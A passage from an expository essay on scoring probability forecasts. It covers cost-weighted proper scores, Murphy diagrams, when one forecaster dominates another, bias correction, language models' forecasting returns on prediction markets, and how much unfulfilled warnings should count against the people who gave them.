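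The Brier and log scores differ more in how much weight they give this disagreement relative to others. Suppose two more forecasters give 50% and 56% to an event that happens. Their Brier scores differ by 0.056, half the Brier gap between 2% and 8%. Their log scores differ by 0.113, only a twelfth of the log gap between 2% and 8%. A forecaster who is good at telling small risks apart can therefore gain much more under the log score than under the Brier score.

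The Brier score can rank a forecaster who rules out a real danger above one who overstates it. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, considers an event with a true probability of 10%. A forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.100, which is better than the 0.1125 for a forecast of 25%, although many people would think 25% was the better answer. The 25% forecast scores worse because the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and this forecast misleads users with thresholds between 10% and 25%, a wider range than the thresholds below 10% at which the 0% forecast misleads users. Yet a user who should act at 2% would be right to act on the 25% forecast and wrong to wait on the 0% forecast.

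### Building unequal costs into the score

The log score gives more weight to low thresholds than to middle ones, but it gives high thresholds just as much. A user whose precaution costs 99% of the loss counts as much as one whose precaution costs 1%. Elliott and colleagues list the weights of several other scores, including two less common symmetric ones and one that favours low thresholds. The table gives these weights relative to the weight at a 50% threshold.

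| Score | Weight w(t), up to a constant | At 1% | At 10% | At 50% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spherical | (1 − 2t + 2t²)^(−3/2) | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Log | 1/(t(1 − t)) | 25 | 2.8 | 1 | 25 |
| Boosting | (t(1 − t))^(−3/2) | 127 | 4.6 | 1 | 127 |
| Asymmetric | 1/t | 50 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Elliott and colleagues see no obvious reason why symmetric weights should suit public forecasts in general. Their example is deciding whether to admit a plant or animal that might become invasive. Wrongly classing it as safe may be devastating for the public, while wrongly classing it as unsafe mainly hurts the importer. For a forecast probability p, the asymmetric score in the last row gives a penalty of p if the event does not happen and −log p + p − 1 if it does. This score is strictly proper, so the unequal costs give a forecaster no reason to exaggerate the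 danger.

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, replaced the short list of standard scores with a family that has two adjustable parameters, α and β:

w(t) = t^(α − 1) (1 − t)^(β − 1).

This is the shape of the beta distribution. Setting both parameters to 1 gives equal weights, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. When both are positive, the average threshold is α/(α + β), and a larger α + β concentrates the weights more tightly around it. For example, α = 1 and β = 3 give an average of 25% with widely spread weights, while α = 30 and β = 90 give the same average but put nearly all the weight between about 17% and 33%.

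Merkle and Steyvers suggest first choosing the average threshold from the relative costs of a false alarm and a miss, then trying a few values of α + β, which they interpret as roughly how certain the user is about the costs. In their data on forecasts of world events, the choice of α + β mattered little when the average threshold was between 20% and 80%, but more when the threshold was closer to 0% or 100%.

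Unfortunately, a user has an extreme threshold when a miss is a hundred times worse than a false alarm. With α = 1 and β = 99, the average threshold is 1%, and 90% of the weight is below 2.3%. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average is still 1%, but more than half the weight is on thresholds below 0.01%. Few users who say "about 1%, but I'm not sure" would mean to put so much weight on thresholds that low. Flores and colleagues doubt that practitioners can choose or defend a parameter for the spread.

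*Evaluating Probabilities* (Winkler, 1994) addresses a different problem, which is that forecasts of a rare event can score well without any skill. This happens because, under the usual scores, a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects her worst score when the probability is 50%. Winkler developed asymmetric rules that measure skill better and make scores more comparable between situations, and applied one to rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service.

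A quadratic rule of this kind subtracts the Brier score of a constant forecast b from the forecaster's Brier score on each question. It then divides the result by b² if she said less than b, and by (1 − b)² if she said b or more. Someone who always says b scores 0, and a perfect forecaster scores −1. With b set to a base rate of 5%, each threshold below 5% has 361 times the weight of each threshold above it. These weights come from the base rate and not from anybody's costs, though they may look as if they were chosen for cautious users. A user whose threshold is 20% would have almost no weight in the score.

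In *Tailored Scoring Rules for Probabilities* (2011), Johnstone, Jose and Winkler based the score on the user's own costs. If she can say how good or bad each outcome would be for her after each possible action, then the value to her of the result she gets by acting on the forecast is a proper score for it. The log score, for example, suits a gambler whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her wealth. Merkle and Steyvers point out that a user often can't state these values in a complicated situation, and that the approach doesn't work when several people with different stakes use the same forecast.

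Scores for forecasts of quantities also implicitly penalize some errors more than others. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, compared a bell-curve forecast with twice the true variance to one with half the true variance. The vaguer forecast gets the better log score, while the overconfident one does better on the continuous ranked probability score, another common proper score.

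### The objection that nobody holds most of these cost ratios

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, objected to using equal weights in medicine. They imagine that 20% of patients have a disease, such as an aggressive infection, that is fatal if doctors miss it and easy to cure if they catch it. One test detects 95% of cases but clears only half of the healthy patients. Another detects only 50% of cases but clears 95% of the healthy patients. Doctors should clearly prefer the first test, but the second has a much better Brier score.

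In the table, a positive result counts as a forecast of 100% and a negative result as 0%. Net benefit adjusts the hits for false alarms, and higher values are better. The last column gives the average regret over thresholds from 5% to 20%. Lower values are better for both regret and the Brier score.

| Policy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Average regret, 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.059 |
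| Follow the specific test | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.093 |
| Treat everybody | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0.100 |
| Treat nobody | 0.20 | 0 | 0.175 |

Treating nobody gets a better Brier score than following the sensitive test, even though treating nobody would let every patient with the disease die. Treating each test result as a forecast of 0% or 100% makes this problem worse, because those forecasts are badly calibrated. But when Assel and colleagues replaced 0% and 100% with the actual frequency of disease after each result, the specific test still scored better than the sensitive one (0.117 versus 0.139). They found the same problem with two miscalibrated models. The model that underestimated risk had the better Brier score, but the model that overestimated it had the higher net benefit at a 5% threshold.

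Per 100 patients, the sensitive test has 40 false alarms and 1 miss, while the specific test has 4 false alarms and 10 misses. At a threshold t, the sensitive test is better when 36t is less than 9(1 − t), which means at every threshold below 20%. Weighting all thresholds equally is a problem because it puts four fifths of the weight above 20%, on users who would rather risk a death than give four unnecessary courses of antibiotics, and hardly any such users exist.

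Flores and colleagues accept this criticism but draw a different conclusion from it. They keep the Brier score's method of averaging regret and restrict it to plausible thresholds, from a to b. The calculation is simple. Replace every forecast below a with a and every forecast above b with b, and call the result p*. Do the same to the outcome y, which is 0 or 1, and call the result y*. Then

average regret from a to b = [(y − p*)² − (y − y*)²] / (2(b − a)),

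averaged over all the forecasts. With a = 0 and b = 1 this is half the Brier score, as before. The last column of the table comes from this formula, and it puts the sensitive test first. It also puts the specific test slightly ahead of treating everybody, although net benefit at 5% has them the other way round. The two policies cross at a threshold of about 12%, so a range from 5% to 20% includes users on both sides.

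Flores and colleagues also tried the method on models that estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer. Doctors disagree about what level of risk justifies recommending the preventive drug tamoxifen, with published thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3%. The researchers trained one model to do well near 2%. Its ordinary Brier score was the worst of the four models they compared, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the rest, but its average regret between 1.66% and 3% was about 18% lower than the others'. This advantage is unsurprising because they built the model for that range, but the example shows that the ordinary Brier score can badly mislead someone choosing a model for this decision.

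The dispute is narrower than the title of the 2017 paper suggests. Assel and colleagues do not object to the Brier score as a general measure of predictions and have used it while developing models. They also say they did not examine versions with unequal penalties. They prefer to calculate net benefit at several thresholds. Net benefit is harder to average than regret because its unit is one hit, and the value of a hit depends on the threshold. Averaging net benefit is the same as averaging regret with an extra weight of 1/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. For thresholds between 5% and 20%, that weight rises only from 1.05 to 1.25, so the choice makes little difference in that range.

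### What concentrating the weight gives up

A restricted score can't distinguish between forecasts that lie on the same side of the range. Suppose the plausible thresholds run from 1% to 5%, Anna gives a 20% chance of a storm every day, and Ben says either 80% or 5%. Every user in that range would act every day on either forecaster's advice, so both forecasters have an average regret of 0.024. Ben knows far more about storms, but these users would be right not to pay for that knowledge. It would become useful if the town later found a more expensive precaution, with a threshold of 30%, but the restricted score would have given the town no reason to choose Ben.

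Forecasters also have less reason to be precise. Flores and colleagues prove that a restricted score is proper but not strictly proper. With a range of 1% to 10%, someone who believes the chance is 0.01% gets the same score whether she says 0.01%, 0.5% or 1%. She can't expect to score better by misreporting her belief, but rounding it to 1% doesn't lower her score. In the extreme case, all the weight is on a single threshold, and the score depends only on which side of it each forecast falls. The share correct is an example, with its threshold at 50%.

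Smooth weights have the same weakness in a milder form. Merkle and Steyvers note that with α = 30 and β = 90, a forecaster who always says 50% and one who always says 85% get almost the same score. They call such rules "practically non-strict" because they are technically strictly proper but hardly distinguish between many forecasts. One remedy is to take a weighted average of the restricted score and the Brier or log score, with a small share for the latter. The mixture is strictly proper, so it gives some reward for precision at every probability while keeping most of the weight on the range relevant to users.

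Concentrating the weight on a narrow range of thresholds also leaves less evidence for comparing forecasters. Two forecasters' scores on a question differ only if a weighted threshold lies between their forecasts. If all the weight is near 1%, one miss counts as much as about 99 false alarms, so the ranking may depend on a handful of events.

### Choosing the weights

Users who are unsure of their costs need to average scores over a range of thresholds only if the threshold will vary from one decision to the next, or if somebody else will choose it later. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and the loss it prevents is equally likely to be $10 million or $100 million. If the user will learn the size of the loss before she acts, she will use a threshold of 10% in one case and 1% in the other, so a forecaster should be good at both. If she won't, she should act on the expected loss of $55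 million, which gives a threshold of 1.8%, and she can rank forecasters by their regret at that threshold alone.

When scores must be averaged over thresholds, a range of thresholds is usually easier to defend than a precise distribution. The range runs from the probability below which the precaution's harm would outweigh any realistic benefit to the probability above which nobody would still wait. Flores and colleagues recommend weighting the thresholds within this range equally. That works well for a narrow range, but from 1% to 10% it puts 56% of the weight above 5% and only 11% below 2%. If the user is unsure even of the threshold's order of magnitude, the log score's weights are more suitable. Restricted to the same range, they put 31% of the weight above 5% and 29% below 2%.

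Regret as defined here is a fraction of the loss, so equal weights treat two users alike even if one could lose a thousand times more than the other. To minimise the total cost to everybody, each threshold's weight should be proportional to the total loss at stake for the users who have it. In the example with a $1 million precaution, the loss is ten times as large at the 1% threshold as at the 10% threshold, so regret at the 1% threshold should count ten times as much.

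For a public forecast, the choice of weights also determines whose interests count. A town could weight the fishermen and the restaurant owners by their numbers or by their incomes. Statistics can't determine which is right, and Elliott and colleagues note that such a choice may have a social, political or economic motive. Whoever chooses the weights should announce them before seeing the results because, as Merkle and Steyvers warn, a proper score encourages forecasters to be honest but constrains the person who picks the score much less. If the weights are in doubt, repeating the calculation with several plausible ranges can show whether the same forecaster still comes first.

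## When is one forecaster better for everyone, and when does the ranking depend on the user?

One forecaster dominates another if following her causes no more average regret at any decision threshold from 0 to 1, and less at some. Every proper score is a weighted average of those regrets, so she does at least as well under all of them, and nobody has to choose weights. If each forecaster has lower average regret at some thresholds, neither dominates. Some users should then follow one and some the other, and each forecaster does better under some proper score.

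### Building and reading a Murphy diagram

Ehm and colleagues gave the name "Murphy diagram" to a plot of average regret against decision threshold, with one curve for each forecaster. Meteorologists, including Allan Murphy, had drawn similar plots for decades. To find one point on a curve, choose a threshold t, suppose that a user acts whenever the forecast exceeds t, and find her average regret, counting t for each false alarm and 1 − t for each miss. Lower is better. A user who knows her cost ratio needs only the height at that point. The height at 50% is half the share of wrong calls, and the area under the curve is half the Brier score. (Some papers plot twice the regret, which removes both halves.)

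Only a limited number of thresholds need checking to determine whether one forecaster dominates another. As the threshold t moves between two neighbouring stated probabilities, every forecast stays on the same side of it, so the counts of false alarms and misses stay the same and each curve is a straight line. If one line is no higher than another at both ends of that interval, it is no higher in between. The curves can jump at a stated probability, so Ehm and colleagues check the height there and just below it. Two forecasters who each answer 21 questions state at most 42 different probabilities, so 84 comparisons are enough to determine whether one dominates the other.

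Merkle and Steyvers studied ten members of the public who forecast the same 21 world events, such as changes of leader and new conflicts. The researchers could not share the original forecasts, so they published artificial ones with similar properties, in which 3 of the 21 events happen. Forecaster 3 is bold and uses the whole scale from 0% to 100%. Forecaster 7 is timid and never goes below 18% or above 64%. The table gives the average regret of these two forecasters on the artificial data, next to that of the better fixed policy (always acting or never acting).

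| Threshold | Forecaster 3 | Forecaster 7 | Better fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.026 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 10% | 0.043 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 25% | 0.048 | 0.179 | 0.107 |
| 40% | 0.048 | 0.229 | 0.086 |
| 50% | 0.048 | 0.119 | 0.071 |
| 60% | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.057 |
| 75% | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 90% | 0.052 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

On the diagram, forecaster 3's curve starts at zero, rises in small sawteeth, never gets above 0.07, and is flat from 39% to 85%. Forecaster 7's curve climbs steeply to 0.28 just below the 45% threshold, then drops in steps. It falls below forecaster 3's curve at 55%, is above it again between 64% and 67%, and stays below it after that.

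Little of Forecaster 7's advantage on the right of the diagram comes from knowledge. He never says more than 64%, so a user with a higher threshold never acts on his forecasts, and never acting leads to small losses when only 3 of 21 events happen. Forecaster 3 gave 100% to an event that did not happen, so he causes a false alarm at every threshold. Even so, he beats the better fixed policy at every threshold below 67%, while Forecaster 7 beats it only from 55% to 64%.

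When curves cross, the distance between them shows how much a user could lose by choosing the wrong forecaster. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) defines an "informativeness gap" as the most that any user could gain by switching from one forecaster to another, with everyone's stakes put on a common scale. Their formula equals twice the largest vertical distance between the two Murphy curves. The largest distance is 0.236 in forecaster 3's favour, for a user with a threshold just under 45%, and 0.048 in forecaster 7's favour, for a user with a threshold near 100%. Someone who doesn't know her threshold would therefore risk a much smaller loss by choosing forecaster 3.

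### Ten forecasters under three proper scores

Merkle and Steyvers ranked their ten forecasters by the Brier score, the log score and a cost-weighted score from the beta family (α = 9, β = 3), which centres its weight on a threshold of 75%.

| Forecaster | Brier rank | Log rank | Cost-weighted rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
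| 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. It is 0.15 between the Brier and log rankings, 0.31 between the log and cost-weighted rankings, and 0.81 between the Brier and cost-weighted rankings. Despite the 0.81 correlation, forecaster 7 is sixth by Brier score and first by the cost-weighted score.

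The Murphy diagram explains that move. About four fifths of the cost-weighted score's weight is on thresholds above 64%, where a user who follows forecaster 7 never acts. On the artificial data, somebody who answered 0% to all 21 questions would score 0.036 by this rule, better than forecaster 7's 0.039. A strictly proper score can therefore rank a nearly useless forecaster first if its weight is on thresholds where the best policy is to ignore everybody. Putting the weight on high thresholds is also odd for these questions, because Merkle and Steyvers coded each "yes" as a change from the status quo and say such changes usually matter more than their absence, which calls for low thresholds.

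Forecaster 1 fell from third to tenth under the log score because he made extreme forecasts and some were wrong. The size of that penalty is partly arbitrary, because Merkle and Steyvers replaced 0% with 0.01% and 100% with 99.99% to avoid infinite scores. If they had used 1% and 99% on the artificial data, forecaster 3 would have moved from third to first by log score, since most of his penalty comes from the one event to which he gave 100%.

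Merkle and Steyvers caution that they compared only ten forecasters, because volunteers picked their own questions and few had answered the same ones. They think the correlations might vary less in a larger group. The cost-weighted scores also range only from 0.04 to 0.16, so small differences may change the ranking.

Merkle and Steyvers also compared the crowd's average forecast with those of 624 individuals who had each answered at least eight questions. The average beat 519 of them (83%) by Brier score, but only 333 (53%) by a beta-family score with an average threshold of about 10%. The average was good at predicting that nothing would change, but it gave low probabilities to some changes that happened, which the beta-family score penalizes heavily. Merkle and Steyvers don't recommend this particular beta-family score, which barely distinguishes between high forecasts. Still, a good Brier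 score doesn't necessarily make the crowd's average the best guide for a user who fears a rare upheaval.

Ehm and colleagues drew the Murphy diagram for all ten artificial forecasters. Forecaster 3 dominates 6 and 8, and forecaster 5 dominates 10. Those are the only cases of dominance among the 45 pairs, and all three scores in the table rank the dominant forecaster ahead in each. Forecaster 3 has the lowest curve over a wide range of thresholds, but forecasters 2, 5, 7 and 9 each have the lowest curve somewhere. Forecaster 9, for example, is the best choice for a user with a threshold between 2% and 4%.

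### When better information guarantees dominance

Some forecasters are bound to dominate others. Ben, the calibrated forecaster from earlier, says 80% on 20 days and 5% on the other 80. Suppose Dana reads his forecasts and degrades them. When he says 5%, she says "low". When he says 80%, she randomly says "high" three times in four and "low" otherwise. Storms follow 12 of her 15 "high" days and 8 of her 85 "low" days, so she would be calibrated if she said 80% instead of "high" and 9.4% instead of "low".

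No user can do better with Dana's forecasts than with Ben's. Anyone who has Ben's forecasts can roll the dice herself and do exactly as well as Dana's user, so the best way to use Ben's forecasts must be at least as good. Since Ben is calibrated, the best way is to take his numbers at face value.

The statistician David Blackwell developed this comparison in the early 1950s for experiments in general, and DeGroot and Fienberg applied it to forecasters in 1983. They called one forecaster sufficient for another if adding noise to the first forecaster's forecasts can imitate the second's. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one calibrated forecaster is at least as good as another for every user, then adding some form of noise to her forecasts can reproduce the other's.

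For calibrated forecasters there is a simple test. With the loss set to 1, a user with threshold t expects to pay p or t, whichever is less, when the forecast is p. That is t minus the shortfall of p below t, if there is one. Let S(t) be the average shortfall over all forecasts, counting forecasts above t as zero, and let b be the base rate. Her average cost is t − S(t), and perfect foresight would cost tb, so

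regret at t = t(1 − b) − S(t).

Only S(t) depends on the forecaster. If one calibrated forecaster has a larger shortfall than another at every threshold, the first dominates. You can check this from the stated probabilities alone, before the outcomes are known. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (2026) defines Blackwell dominance through a comparison of this kind. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) describe the same result in terms of sharpness, meaning how far forecasts spread towards 0% and 100%. If one of two calibrated forecasters is sharper, it dominates the other.

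But two calibrated forecasters can be sharp over different ranges of probability, as in an example from Dimitriadis and colleagues. The true chance of an event is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. One forecaster states it exactly when it is below 25% or above 75%, and says 50% otherwise. The other states it exactly between 25% and 75%, and says 12.5% below that range and 87.5% above it. Their curves cross at thresholds of 25% and 75%, so the first forecaster is better for users with thresholds outside that range and the second for users with thresholds inside it. At a 10% threshold, regret is 0.045 with the first and 0.050 with the second, while at 50% the figures are 0.156 and 0.125. Since both are calibrated, calibration doesn't help a user choose between them.

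More information makes a forecaster better for everyone if she uses it perfectly. Ehm and colleagues call a forecaster ideal if she states the true probability given everything she knows. They cite a proof by Holzmann and Eulert that if one ideal forecaster knows everything another knows and more, she dominates the other. They also cite an extension by Tsyplakov in which only the better-informed forecaster has to be ideal. As with Ben and Dana, the better-informed forecaster dominates because she could always ignore her extra information.

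Real forecasters seldom meet these conditions, though some come close. Ehm and colleagues compared economists' forecasts of whether the US was in recession with those of a statistical model based on interest rates, over 186 quarters. The economists had lower regret at every threshold, partly because they could see data from the current quarter. (The difference was statistically clear only at low thresholds.)

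A forecaster with more information isn't always better for every user, as Australia's thunderstorm forecasts show. The meteorologists whom Loveday and colleagues studied edited an automated forecast, so they had all its information and more. Their official forecasts matched or beat the automated ones at every threshold except those from 22% to 29%. The meteorologists often capped forecasts just below 30% to match an official outlook that classed storms as "possible" rather than "likely". This helped users with thresholds of 30% or more but misled those with thresholds just below.

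### When to let an expert's probabilities decide

A Murphy diagram compares forecasters' records once the outcomes are known. In *Deference Done Better* (2021), the philosopher Kevin Dorst and colleagues considered how to choose before then. They defined deferring to an expert as preferring to use the expert's opinions over your own for any decision you might face. They proved that this is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours.

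In the cost-loss model, it is easy to say when a user with no evidence of her own should do this. Following the expert beats never acting if acting is worthwhile in the cases where the expert's probability is above her threshold. It beats always acting if waiting is worthwhile in the remaining cases. The expert therefore has to pass two tests at every threshold t:

- when the expert says more than t, the event happens at least a fraction t of the time;
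- when the expert says t or less, the event happens at most a fraction t of the time.

An expert can pass both tests without being calibrated. Feng and colleagues describe a forecaster in a place where it rains half the time. On 99% of days he says 0% or 100% and is right. On the rest he says 49% when the chance is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. These forecasts are slightly backwards, but he still passes both tests at every threshold. Every user does at least as well with him as with somebody who always says 50%. Carla, whose storm forecasts are ten times too low, fails the second test at a 10% threshold because she never says more than 8% and storms come on 20% of days.

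A forecaster can also easily pass both tests without being useful. Anna, who says 20% every day, passes them because following her is always exactly as good as the better fixed policy.

A user who has evidence that the expert lacks, or who has several experts, may do better by combining opinions than by deferring to one person. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) points out that a rule that uses every expert's forecast may beat all the rules that follow a single expert. But calibration alone doesn't determine how to combine the forecasts. Suppose the base rate is 10% and two calibrated experts both say 30%. If they relied on the same report, the combined forecast is 30%. If their evidence is independent, given whether the event will happen, each expert's forecast multiplies the odds by about 3.9, and the combined forecast is 62%. A user with a 50% threshold for acting should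 wait in the first case and act in the second, so she needs to know what evidence the experts used.

### Ranking forecasters after correcting their bias

All the comparisons of real forecasters so far have used their stated numbers without correction. A user who has a forecaster's record can correct the numbers first, which may change the ranking.

Loveday and colleagues simulated two forecasters predicting events whose true probabilities range from 0% to 50% and average 12.5%. One knows the true probabilities exactly but always states double. The other states the true probability plus a random error, typically about ten percentage points. Taken at face value, the doubled forecasts have a Brier score of 0.125, which is worse than the noisy forecasts' 0.108. If a user halves the doubled forecasts, their score improves to 0.100. No correction of the noisy forecasts can match that, because nobody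 can subtract a random error without knowing what it was.

The same reversal happened with real forecasts of solar flares, which Dimitriadis and colleagues compared over 577 days. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. To measure how much of each score came from bias, the researchers sorted each forecaster's probabilities from lowest to highest. Wherever a higher forecast went with a lower frequency of flares, they pooled neighbouring forecasts until the frequency never fell as the forecast rose. They then replaced each forecast with the flare frequency in its pool. After this correction, Dublin had the better score, 0.159 against Korea's 0.176. Dublin's forecasts held more information, but bias had made their original score worse than Korea's.

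Those corrected scores look somewhat better than they should because the researchers fitted the correction to the same days they scored it on. Loveday and colleagues use the same method as a diagnosis and say that a correction meant for real use needs testing on separate data.

More detailed corrections need more past data. Suppose a user replaces each of K stated probability levels with the frequency observed over n past cases, and the forecaster used all the levels equally often. Errors in those frequencies add about KB/n to the future Brier score, where B is the score after a perfect correction. With ten levels and Dublin's B of roughly 0.16, the added penalty is about 1.6/n. Corrected Dublin forecasts would score better than uncorrected Korean ones once this penalty fell below 0.025, which takes about 64 days of past data. A one-number correction, such as halving every forecast, needs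 fewer cases but works only if the bias has that form.

Checking low probabilities takes far more forecasts, because the precision of an observed frequency depends on how many events have happened. Estimating a frequency to within a factor of two, with 95% confidence, takes about eight events. If a forecaster gives 1% and is right, eight events will take about 800 forecasts. A user with a threshold near 1% will rarely have that many, so she has to rank forecasters by their stated numbers or assume that a bias seen at higher probabilities also holds at low ones.

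### Do language models with better scores earn more?

Researchers who test language models as forecasters have begun to report what a trader would earn by following them, as well as a probability score. The two are closely related. On a prediction market, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens has a price m between 0 and 1. A trader buys "yes" if her forecast is above m and "no" otherwise. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, her profit on one contract, before fees, is

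|y − m| − 2 × (regret at threshold m).

Because the first term is the same for every forecaster, ranking forecasters by profit with one contract per question is the same as ranking them by regret at the market's prices. The Brier score spreads its weight over all thresholds, so it can rank forecasters differently than profit does, for the same reason that Murphy curves can cross.

For instance, suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 20 cents, and the event's true chance is 30%. One model's forecast is 19% and another's is 60%. The first is much closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score, but it is below the price, so a trader who relies on it buys "no" and loses 10 cents per contract on average. A trader who relies on the second buys "yes" and gains 10 cents on average.

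*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) scored language models on 1,367 events by Brier score, calibration and market return. It gave all the models the same news and prices, and it shows that a better Brier score can go with a lower return. *Prediction Arena* (2026) had six models trade on the exchange Kalshi for 34 days early in 2026. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 4.4% to 26.8%. The ranking by return closely followed the share of markets each model got right, which was 51.9% for the best model and 15.4% for the worst. But that share is not a probability score, and it depends on which bets a model chooses. For example, a trader who buys only 10-cent contracts makes a profit if 15.4% of them pay out.

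Returns also depend on how a model trades. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecaster fixed and changed only the rules for selecting bets, sizing them and limiting risk. These changes materially affected the results, though the sample was modest and the paper calls its findings preliminary. A model that places its own bets can therefore move up or down a ranking by return even if its forecasts stay the same.

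*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) also reports both Brier scores and returns, but for election models and markets, not language models. No polling model would have made money against Kalshi in any group of presidential contests in 2024. In the Senate races, a trader who believed *The Economist*'s model would have lost 7 cents per dollar staked, while one who believed FiveThirtyEight's model would have earned 5 cents. These contests were all part of one election, in which polling errors tend to go the same way, so they provide far fewer independent tests than there were contests. Even if profit and Brier score always ranked forecasters the same way, that would be of limited help to a user whose threshold is 1%, since the choice of which side to bet on in a contract priced at 50 cents depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 50%.

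## Should unfulfilled warnings count against the person who gave them?

"Crying wolf" used to mean giving a warning you knew was false. People now use it for any warning that isn't followed by a disaster, including an honest warning about a small chance of one. Most disasters worth warning about are unlikely, so even someone who gives good warnings will look wrong most of the time.

Suppose that losing a flock costs a village 100 times as much as turning out to guard it. If the villagers turn out 100 times and meet one wolf, they have spent exactly what the wolf would have cost them. They therefore break even at 99 false alarms for each real attack, which corresponds to the threshold C/L of 1%. A lookout whose warnings come true only 2% of the time still saves the village money.

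This reasoning seems to excuse too much. A lookout who shouts at random is also wrong nearly every time, and he can also say that the danger was real but unlikely. If unfulfilled warnings never count against anyone, the village can't tell the two lookouts apart, and nobody who gives a warning can ever be shown wrong.

### How much a run of failures proves

Each unfulfilled warning should count against the person who gave it, but only slightly. Suppose the villagers don't know whether their lookout is good, with 5% of his warnings coming true, or nearly useless, with only 0.1% coming true. The table gives the chance that each kind of lookout would have a run of only unfulfilled warnings, and the factor by which such a run should multiply the odds that he is nearly useless.

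| Failures in a row | Chance if 5% come true | Chance if 0.1% come true | Shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% | 1.05 |
| 20 | 36% | 98% | 2.7 |
| 46 | 9% | 96% | 10 |
| 92 | 0.9% | 91% | 102 |

If the villagers first thought the lookout as likely to be useless as not, twenty failures should leave them 73% sure that he is useless. The chance that his next warning is right is then 27% × 5% + 73% × 0.1%, or 1.4%. This is above their 1% threshold, so they should still turn out for the twenty-first. They should stop only after 30 failures, or after 10 if turning out were twice as burdensome.

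A warning from the good lookout is 50 times as likely to come true as one from the useless lookout, so one success shifts the odds as far as 78 failures shift them the other way. This assumes that the warnings are independent. Twenty warnings about the same wolf in the same week provide little more evidence than one.

How much an unfulfilled warning should count against someone also depends on how confident they were. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on failed warnings, considers the fear that sending a new type of US weapon to Ukraine might provoke Russia into using a tactical nuclear weapon. One theory puts the chance at 2% for each new weapon, and another puts it at zero. Someone who initially considers the theories equally likely should still give the first a 48.5% probability after three deliveries without a nuclear attack. If the first theory had put the chance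 at 90% for each weapon, its probability would have fallen to 0.1%.

Some risks also grow from one warning to the next, even when the earlier warnings go unfulfilled. The essay imagines a doctor whose patient takes 100 mg of an experimental drug, then 250 mg, then 500 mg. The doctor warns against each dose and the patient is fine each time, so he laughs at the next warning, takes 1,000 mg and dies. If the doctor had thought the lethal dose was equally likely to be anywhere up to 1,000 mg, she would have put the risk at 10% for the first dose, 17% for the second (150/900), 33% for the third and 100% for the fourth.

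The essay contrasts this with somebody who says at every election that the winners will abolish elections. Nothing makes that more likely each time, so once the warner has lost credibility, a listener should return to the probability she had before she heard him. A dishonest warner could claim that his danger is always the growing kind and always one dose away, but he can't do so indefinitely if he has to say beforehand how fast the risk rises.

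### What a warner has to state before anyone can check

Intelligence agencies have had good reasons to avoid forecasts that could be proved wrong. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), argue that an agency that expects blame for every surprise will write estimates that fit any outcome. They invent a typical example, which says that North Korea will "quite likely" continue its threats but that its change of leader raises "the possibility of sharp policy shifts" towards either confrontation or conciliation. That estimate would look right after a nuclear attack, after economic reforms, or if nothing changed. Readers also disagree widely about how probable words like "might" and "possibly" make an event, so one may take "could happen" to mean 20% and another 80%.

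A single outcome can't refute a stated probability unless the probability was 0% or 100%, but a series of outcomes can discredit a series of probabilities. Someone who assigns a 5% probability to each of 100 independent dangers expects about five of them to happen. If none does, either her probabilities were too high or she had bad luck, and the chance of that result if her probabilities were right is 0.6%.

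The log score makes this comparison automatically. After twenty unfulfilled warnings, a warner who said 5% each time has a total penalty of 1.03, and one who said 0.1% has a total of 0.02. The difference, 1.01, is the natural logarithm of 2.7, the factor by which the odds shift after twenty failures in the table above. Scoring both warners' probabilities on the same questions therefore counts each unfulfilled warning in proportion to the evidence it provides, and nobody has to decide whether a 5% warning "failed".

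The record of a warner's judgments has to include the occasions when she saw no danger, because without them nobody can calculate how many events she missed. Relying on memory would leave those occasions out, since her critics will remember the false alarms and her admirers will remember the one warning that came true.

### Separating caution from skill

Two people can be equally good at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones and still give very different numbers of false alarms. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgments, separates this ability from a person's readiness to warn. It assumes that every case shows some evidence of danger. Cases in which the event will happen show more of it on average, but some harmless cases show more than some dangerous ones.

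In the usual version, the evidence in each group follows a bell curve of the same width. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures skill. The warner chooses a cutoff and warns whenever the evidence exceeds it. If the cutoff is k standard deviations above the peak for harmless cases, then

false-alarm rate = Φ(−k) and detection rate = Φ(d′ − k),

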